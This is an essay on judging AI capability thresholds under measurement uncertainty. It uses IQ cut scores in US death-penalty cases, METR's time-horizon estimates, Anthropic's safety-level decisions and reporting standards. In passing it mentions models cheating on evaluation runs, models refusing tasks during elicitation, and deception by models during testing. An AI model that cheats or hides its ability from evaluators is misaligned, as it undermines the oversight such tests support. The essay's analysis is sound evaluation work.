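Under the cost rule, a line at 50% means the two mistakes are equally bad. A line at 17% means one is about five times as bad as the other, and a line at 2.5% means 39 times. Alito is right that a margin of error contains a hidden judgement about this, and that no statistics textbook can supply the correct one. But the majority's low line only gave the prisoner a chance to present more evidence. A state could still require him to prove his disability at the end. Hearing more evidence does far less harm than a wrongful execution, so it makes sense to set a low line for looking further and a higher one for the final decision.

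### Five scores from 72 to 78

In Moore v. Texas (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court applied Hall to a prisoner with a score of 74. His range was 69 to 79, so the Texas court also had to consider his everyday functioning. The Texas court had dismissed the lower part of the range, partly because he might have been depressed or made little effort during the test, but the justices ruled that such reasons could not narrow the range.

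Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for murder, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal court noted that his lowest score could mean an IQ of 69, considered evidence about the rest of his life, and found him intellectually disabled in what it called a close case. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) it dismissed the case on 21 May without answering, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) lists the question as unresolved.

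The numbers depend heavily on how sure one should be. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 and every IQ is equally plausible before the test.

| Method | Probability that the true IQ is 70 or below |
|---|---|
| Lowest score only | 25% |
| Average of all five, independent errors | 0.03% |
| Average of all five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2% |

In a dissent, Justice Alito called it "flagrantly unsound" to decide from the lower end of the lowest score's range. He imagined a pupil who takes a test every year, gets eleven scores in the 80s, 90s and 100s and one 71, and still counts as possibly disabled. He would let courts calculate a composite score, take the median, or accept an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Justice Sotomayor, writing with Justice Jackson, replied that none of the experts in the case had combined the scores in any of these ways, and defended considering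 all the scores alongside the other evidence.

Alito has the stronger statistical argument if the scores are the only evidence and their errors are mostly independent. But the majority in Hall pointed out that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar scores. Running the same ten tasks a hundred times has the same problem.

### How far the comparison with people goes

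A capability test also applies a cut score to one individual, so Hall's remedy suits it well. When a score is within the margin of error of the cut score, the evaluator should look at another kind of evidence, such as a trial of whether novices do better with the model's help, or experts' attempts to use the model for the task of concern.

The comparison fails because mistakes harm different parties in the two settings. Smith and Hall faced death if a court wrongly placed them above the line, and each had a right to a fair hearing. When an evaluator wrongly clears an AI model, the harm falls mostly on the public, which isn't a party to the decision. A false alarm harms the developer, which often also runs the test. Letting the developer choose the line would be at least as odd as letting the party with the most to gain choose it in court.

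Moore's rule about poor effort would also be dangerous if evaluators copied it. Alito cites psychologists who consider a person's higher scores more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety or deliberate failure can lower a score, while hardly anything raises it above the person's real level. Sotomayor cites a professional association that warns the true score may be even lower than a group of scores near the boundary. For AI models, weak elicitation makes the first argument a strong one, and it points toward more safeguards. An evaluator who knows that a model had poor tools or refused some of the tasks should raise the estimate of its ability, not ignore the problem. (Simply taking the best of several scores would go too far, because luck can raise a score as well as lower it.)

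Execution is also permanent, while a developer can remove safeguards later if further tests show that the model doesn't need them. Failing to add safeguards that are needed is more likely to be irreversible, since nobody can take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once they have been stolen. That is a good reason to require less certainty for adding safeguards than for, say, abandoning a model.

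### What developers have committed to

As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden on the company to show that a model was below a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, stronger protections were mandatory if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This rule requires proof that the model hasn't crossed the threshold and adds a guard band. The wording doesn't specify the width of the band or the probability required, so two careful people could apply it differently to the same results.

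That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard without having determined that the model needed it. The standard protects against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and against theft of the model's weights. The newsletter Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company called its use of the standard "precautionary and provisional" because it couldn't clearly rule out the risks. For the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had concluded that the lower standard was enough.

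The harm from a false alarm was probably modest in this case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the safeguards in anticipation of models that might need them. The safeguards target a narrow class of requests about weapons, require a moderate amount of extra computing, and occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. With drawbacks this limited, even a fairly small probability that the model had crossed the threshold would justify the safeguards.

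Other developers' practices also allow for uncertainty. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes a common sequence. A developer first compares the new model with an earlier one it considered safe. If that doesn't show the new model is below the threshold, the developer tests whether it can do the hardest steps of an attack and, if necessary, simulates large parts of the attack. A model that does well on the hardest steps may get precautionary safeguards or go on to the next test. This is close to an "undecided" rule with the burden of proof on the developer, but the choice between safeguards and more testing determines how much risk the public faces in the meantime.

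The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set indicator thresholds for automated tests. A model that reached one might have the dangerous capability, and an internal safety group could then decide that the model had crossed the capability threshold, decide that it had not, or ask for deeper research. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The guard band in DeepMind's framework therefore allowed for growth in ability between tests as well as for measurement error.

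The decision will be harder when the safeguards don't exist yet. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, it also had to rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the next level of protection. If a developer can't rule that out and hasn't built the protection, acting as if the model has crossed the threshold means delaying the release. A false alarm then does much more harm, which is a legitimate reason to require more confidence before acting. But the developer also has the strongest motive to exaggerate that harm in this situation, so the required level of confidence, like the cut score, should be set before the test.

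## What have evaluators reported when a model was near a threshold?

In 2026, METR and Anthropic both reported results close to a limit. METR was measuring the length of tasks the newest models could complete, but its suite contained few tasks long enough to test them. Anthropic had to judge whether its models were speeding up its own AI research enough to reach a threshold in its safety policy. Its evidence included a staff survey in February and benchmark trends later in the year, and METR reviewed its conclusions both times.

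### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR runs a model six times on every task. Automated checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores. METR then fits the curve described earlier to find the horizon h and slope β that best match the model's results.

Some tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar ones. To stop large families from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of k tasks a weight of 1/√k, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The interval comes from a bootstrap with three levels:

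1. Draw task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way, and then draw attempts at each task.
3. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the 50% horizon.
4. Repeat many times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded horizons.

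The interval therefore describes how much the horizon would vary with a new set of similar tasks, which is the kind of uncertainty that matters for a threshold. It does not account for errors in the human task times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on two sets of tasks

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. One of the researchers behind the method, writing for METR, said they had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR thought the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

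METR then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new suite, METR put the same model at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR's time horizons have no official threshold. To see what the intervals would mean for a decision, suppose a policy required safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of eight hours or more.

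| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower end | Rough chance of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 228 tasks | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| Opus 4.5, 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.6, 228 tasks | 12 hours | 5 to 66 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.82 |
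| Mythos Preview (early version), 228 tasks | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.98 |

(The last column treats each interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, wider on one side than the other, and uses no other prior information. For Mythos Preview it takes 16 hours as the estimate.)

The new tasks raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% but lowered the chance that it had reached eight hours from 0.25 to 0.17. Most of the earlier chance had come from the long upper tail, which the extra tasks shortened. A developer trying to show that this model was below eight hours would have benefited from paying for more long tasks, even though the model's estimate rose.

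Changing the suite can also move the estimate itself. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR found that horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, so this shift equals nearly three months of progress at that rate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

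The choice of required reliability affects the result even more than the choice of task suite. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had recorded at 50% reliability, but its horizon at 80% reliability was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. The two figures imply a shallow curve, with a slope β of about 0.6. A policy that required 80% reliability would therefore have counted Opus 4.5 as no advance, even though it was a clear advance at 50%.

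### Why the upper end widens first

The tasks a model solves set a lower limit on its time horizon, but evaluators need tasks it fails to set an upper limit, and a test suite contains few of those for a strong model. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The journalist Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker said the team was "increasingly nervous" about publishing such results.

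The upper end is less stable because only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and some bootstrap resamples include very few of them. If each task is treated as its own family, a resample contains these five tasks five times on average, counting repeats, but 12% of resamples contain them twice or less. Those resamples have hardly any failures on long tasks to lower the fitted curve, so the fitted horizon can be far beyond the longest task. With 31 long tasks, an equally severe shortage would occur in fewer than one resample in 1,000. The lower end is steadier because it depends on the shorter tasks, which are plentiful in every resample.

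METR reported a minimum for Mythos Preview, putting its horizon at 16 hours or more. On the day it added the model to its chart, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Reporting a minimum was better than giving a single best estimate, because the suite could still support a claim about the lower end. This minimum is enough to show that the model crosses a policy's eight-hour threshold, but not enough to decide whether it crosses a 30-hour one.

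### What the interval for Opus 4.6 leaves out

METR also recalculated its horizons under other assumptions, paying special attention to Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model on the chart. Nearly every change shortened the 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove a penalty that METR had included by mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
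| Count only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

(METR has already removed the mistaken penalty from its 12-hour estimate. The effects overlap, so they cannot simply be added together.)

Near the end of the suite, a better record can produce a shorter estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve could be steeper. The mistaken penalty also made the curves too shallow, which is why it lengthened the horizons of the strongest models.

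Errors in the task times bias the result in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so a model that solves those tasks is likely to get too much credit.

The private tasks lower the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0% to 50% and Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation work and that a few tasks can change the estimate this much. If the interval kept its proportions, the chance that Opus 4.6 had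 reached the imaginary policy's eight-hour threshold would fall from 0.82 to about 0.45.

METR notes that reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the published interval, and it considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty. This is more reassuring about the interval's width than about the point estimate of 12 hours, because most of the alternatives are lower.

### Does an extra hour always mean the same thing?

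METR assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models. They let difficulty rise along a flexible curve with the time humans take, and allowed tasks from the same family to be unusually hard or easy together. They also allowed for repeated runs tending to agree. Under METR's usual assumptions, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous, but 83% were.

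Task difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the flexible curve changed the horizon estimate substantially, in some cases moving it outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided.

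A cut score in hours is unreliable where the difficulty curve flattens, because the error in the logarithm of the horizon is roughly the error in ability divided by the curve's slope. Where the slope is a quarter of its usual value, the same error in ability causes four times the usual error in the logarithm, so an error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction becomes a factor of about 5.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the straight line that fits most of the current ones. METR's far longer tasks from November 2026 should help to limit the upper end, but anyone setting a threshold at, say, a month of human work can't assume that difficulty rises as much from a week to a month as it does from a day and a half to a week. Their direct estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), so METR's ranking of models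 is probably sound even where its conversion into hours is not.

The tasks may also be cleaner than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is evidence against treating a model's time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to it. It is less relevant to a threshold for danger, since an attacker may accept a tool that often fails.

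### A survey of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

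In its original review, METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

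METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The effect of such a mistake depends on the sample. Suppose nobody in a survey of 16 people says "yes", but one of them didn't answer. Counting that person as a "no" gives a 95% upper limit of 17% on the share of similar staff who would say "yes". Leaving the person out raises the limit only to 18%, but if the missing answer would have been "yes", the limit is 26%.

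These limits account only for chance in who responded. If staff generally misjudge what the model can do, a survey of the whole company would repeat the error. The interval would still describe the share of "yes" answers, not the model's ability. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

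METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. A respondent could be working much faster because of the model and still truthfully answer that it can't replace a researcher.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it also had evidence that Anthropic had not used. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had done further evaluations, and no one had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes.

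By autumn, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that people using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain is not the same as a gain for the company.

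A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1/(1 − s + s/12)

A twelvefold gain on 52% of the work would make research as a whole only 1.9 times as fast. Nobody knows the real share, and progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to finish.

### Has the pace of progress doubled?

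Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, to two years' worth in one, whether the company has observed the speed-up or expects it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

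From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. METR's main numerical evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the scores' growth rate since October 2025 with their earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | |
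| METR, growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

METR's first range is a statistical interval for the ratio between two growth rates. Its second is a judgement based on all the evidence. METR says 1.3 and 3 would not surprise it, but doesn't attach a probability to them. Both ranges include values well below and well above 2.

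A trend like this is based on few models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Opus 4.6 and found growth of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the error. Because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, it did not advance the frontier, and Anthropic left it out of its comparison of growth rates.

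The choice of models also explains why METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out. An outside evaluator without access to the internal models would have had weaker evidence and a lower estimate.

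Treating the statistical interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as before, gives a probability of about 0.4 that benchmark progress had at least doubled. But the threshold concerns progress that AI itself has accelerated. METR's guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If only that part counts, total progress has to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI has contributed a doubling:

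1 + 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 2

The probability of that is about 0.2. So two people who accept all of METR's numbers could still disagree about the verdict because they interpret the threshold differently.

An evaluator's prior would affect the estimate here too. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. An evaluator with a prior of 1.2, give or take 20%, would have estimated about 1.6 after seeing METR's benchmark result.

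Other errors could make the ratio too high or too low. If the earlier growth rate was unusually low, the ratio is too high, and raising that rate by 10% would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.7. METR also cautions that the result covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that messier tasks may not show the same acceleration, and that METR's own team had some disagreements. Epoch AI, which had raised the same doubt about its own results, found no acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

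### Evidence the public can't check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic had the right to redact. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The benchmark trend and METR's description of its conclusions remained public, so an outsider can reconstruct the figure of 1.9 much better than the overall range of 1.3 to 3.

METR also compared the August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". If so, Anthropic already had better evidence in August than it made public, and a shortage of data was not the only problem.

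Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

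The second reason is partly persuasive, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger the threshold is meant to address. It applies much less to simple facts about the estimate, such as how many models each growth rate is based on or how much the result changes when one is left out. Anthropic had already published such figures for its trend up to Opus 4.6.

### A verdict based on what comes next

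After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Including expected progress in the threshold works like a guard band. Anthropic didn't have to determine whether the current speed-up was 1.9 or 2.1, a difference far too small to detect with its data. If the pace was still rising, waiting until the whole interval was above 2 would have meant acting long after the crossing. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and a company that can choose its forecast has some control over when it crosses the threshold.

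The current evidence might have been enough to justify the stronger safeguards without a forecast. At a 0.4 probability that AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, adopting them was worthwhile if a miss was at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a probability of 0.2, a miss had to be at least four times as bad. Someone who accepted either ratio could have supported the safeguards in early November while still thinking the doubling had probably not happened.

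## What should a report of a threshold result say?

Educational testers have long had rules for reporting scores near a cut score. Three American professional associations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. When a cut score is used to classify people, Standard 2.14 requires reporting the standard error of measurement near that score, because the average error for the whole test can be misleading there. Standard 2.16 requires an estimate of the percentage of test takers who would be classified the same way on two replications of the test. Standard 5.21 requires a clear account of how and why the testers chose the cut score.

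On the ten-task test, the standard error at the cut score is 0.77. If seven successes count as crossing, two tests of a model exactly at the cut score give the same verdict only 52% of the time. A threshold report should include both numbers so that readers don't treat a single verdict as settled. It also needs the rates of misses and false alarms, because a test can be consistently wrong.

### Which rules for AI are binding?

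The *Standards* are professional norms, and most guidance on reporting AI tests is voluntary too. The main exception is the EU's AI Act. Its Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, keep them secure, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission due to start enforcing them a year later. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate or report the uncertainty of a test result.

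Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

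Companies that sign the code commit to a written framework that describes tiers of risk and the criteria for accepting a risk. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and state the uncertainties in that estimate. Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain this margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The margin serves as a guard band, and the conditions serve as a statement of what would change the decision, but the company can choose how to express the uncertainty of any particular test.

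The American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of it, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes other advice in the draft, such as considering whether to publish results for individual items and warning readers that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment.

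*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, and why, before they run any tests. But it doesn't cover interpreting results or testing agents, so it gives little help with a threshold decision based on ten agent tasks.

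The most detailed proposal is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They cover, among other things:

- which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them before the test
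- the number of items and runs, with a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion
- any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a clear report of a poor test can get full marks. Its criterion for uncertainty can also easily be met with an interval that is too narrow. Its sample text gives a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval is the mean plus or minus twice 8.2/√10, so it appears to account only for variation between runs, not for the choice of questions.

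| Rules | Binding? | Uncertainty of a test result | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing *Standards* | No | Error near the cut score, and consistency of decisions | Document how the cut score was chosen |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No method specified | None specified |
| EU code of practice | No, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Safety margin, in a form the company chooses | Risk tiers and acceptance criteria |
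| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Interval or standard error | Outside its main subject |
| STREAM | No | Interval or another measure, and number of runs | Score ranges, and whether set in advance |

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers the probability that the model has crossed the threshold or how often the decision rule would be wrong, which are the two numbers that matter most for this decision.

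### The contents of an adequate report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to check a threshold decision, and what can go wrong if the evaluator leaves it out.

| What to report | The problem without it |
|---|---|
| The cut score and decision rule, and when the evaluator fixed them | Someone could move the line after seeing the score |
| The number of tasks, task families and runs | A thousand runs of ten tasks can pass for a thousand tasks |
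| The response curve, estimator and prior | The same seven successes can give an ability of 1.12 or 0.72 |
| An interval, and the sources of error it covers | Readers may assume that it covers everything |
| The crossing probability under several priors | Nobody can see how much the verdict depends on assumptions |
| The rates of misses and false alarms at stated abilities | Nobody can tell whether the test would have caught a dangerous model |
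| Errors that go only one way | A model with poor tools looks like a weak model |
| Results that would change the decision | A provisional decision becomes permanent by default |

The evaluator should also name the method used to calculate any interval for a success rate, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual method gives intervals that are far too narrow on small tests. Publishing the difficulty and result of each task lets others redo the analysis with their own assumptions, such as a curve with unequal slopes.

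The EU code provides a useful minimum for elicitation. It requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An evaluator can report the hours spent, the tools provided and the number of refusals. These details don't measure how much the test may understate the model's ability, but together they help a reader judge whether a large shortfall is plausible.

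The last item in the table takes a small calculation. Suppose the evaluator requires safeguards when the probability of crossing is at least 0.09, so they are applied after seven successes. If the model then attempts ten new tasks with the same difficulties and solves five, the probability falls to 0.11, which is still above 0.09. If it solves four, the probability is 0.05 and the safeguards can be removed. A model of ability 0, one unit below the cut score, would solve four or fewer only 36% of the time, so a developer confident that its model is safe might prefer a longer second test.

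### Two reports of the same result

A poor report of the ten-task example could be very short:

> The model scored 7/10, below threshold.

With maximum likelihood, the verdict would have been "above threshold". A better report takes about 150 words:

> Before testing, we set the cut score at an ability of 1 and decided to add safeguards if the probability that the model had reached it was at least 9%, because we consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. The model solved seven of ten unrelated tasks, with one run each. The probability that it has reached the cut score is 32% (Rasch model, standard normal prior), and between 6% and 78% under five other priors. Its estimated ability is 0.7 (posterior mean), with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.9. The interval accounts for chance and the choice of tasks, but not for errors in task difficulties, grading or prompts. Because 32% is above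 9%, we are adding safeguards. Our rule misses 5% of models at ability 1.5 and flags 36% of models at ability 0. If weak elicitation hid half a unit of ability, the probability that the model has reached the cut score is 64%. We will remove the safeguards if the model solves at most four of ten new tasks of the same difficulties.

The longer report leads to the opposite action. It also lets critics object to the cost ratio or the prior, or point out that one of the six priors would have led to no safeguards. Critics can't raise these objections to the short report because it doesn't state its assumptions.

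How much of this should come first depends on who will use the report. Gekker and colleagues recommend settling, before designing a test, whether its results will go to experts for analysis or straight to the decision-maker. An official with five minutes mainly needs the probability, the action and the condition for reversing it. Experts also need the task results and the code.

### How people misread uncertainty

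Even a complete report can fail if its readers misunderstand the numbers. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 psychology researchers and 476 students six statements about the meaning of a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were wrong under the strict definition. The researchers endorsed 3.45 on average, hardly fewer than the first-year students' 3.51.

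More than half of the researchers accepted the statement, one of the six, that the true value had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. That misreads a confidence interval, because the 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value over many repetitions. A credible interval can be read that way, which is a good practical reason to report one and state the prior beside it.

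Error bars on charts cause similar trouble. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to move two averages until they were just significantly different. Many of the 473 respondents made serious mistakes, and they often failed to distinguish bars that show a confidence interval from bars that show one standard error, which are about half as long. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* objects that AI companies commonly use the shorter kind, which can make one model look like a clear winner when it isn't. On the ability scale, a bar of one standard error around the maximum likelihood estimate for seven successes would run from 0.3 to 1.9, while a 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.6.

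Like charts, words for probability are easily misread. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the official vocabulary of US intelligence agencies, in which "unlikely" means a probability between 20% and 45%. They asked 924 participants what probabilities the writer of a statement meant by such terms. With no guidance, 32% of answers on average matched the official meaning, compared with 66% when the numbers followed the term in brackets. Putting the same numbers in a pop-up or a separate table did not substantially improve the results. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found a similar benefit from adding numbers to statements about climate change, in samples from 24 countries. Without the numbers, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

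Wording can also affect a decision when readers understand the probability correctly. Teigen and Brun (1999) asked students whether a friend should try a new migraine treatment. About 90% recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, though people interpreted both phrases as a probability of roughly 30% to 35%. The crossing probability of 0.32 is in the same range, so a developer could truthfully write either that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold or that there is a real possibility that it has, and readers would probably react very differently. The report should therefore give the number and compare it with the probability at which the developer acts, as in "32%, and we act at 9%".

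A picture may also help. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) showed people the possible arrival times of a bus as a small set of equally probable dots. People's probability estimates varied somewhat less with the dots than with a smooth curve, which produced about 1.15 times the variance. A 20-dot picture of the ten-task example would have six dots at or above the cut score. These experiments mostly tested students, researchers or the public, so they are only indirect evidence about officials and executives who decide on safeguards.

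### False precision, convenient priors and other objections

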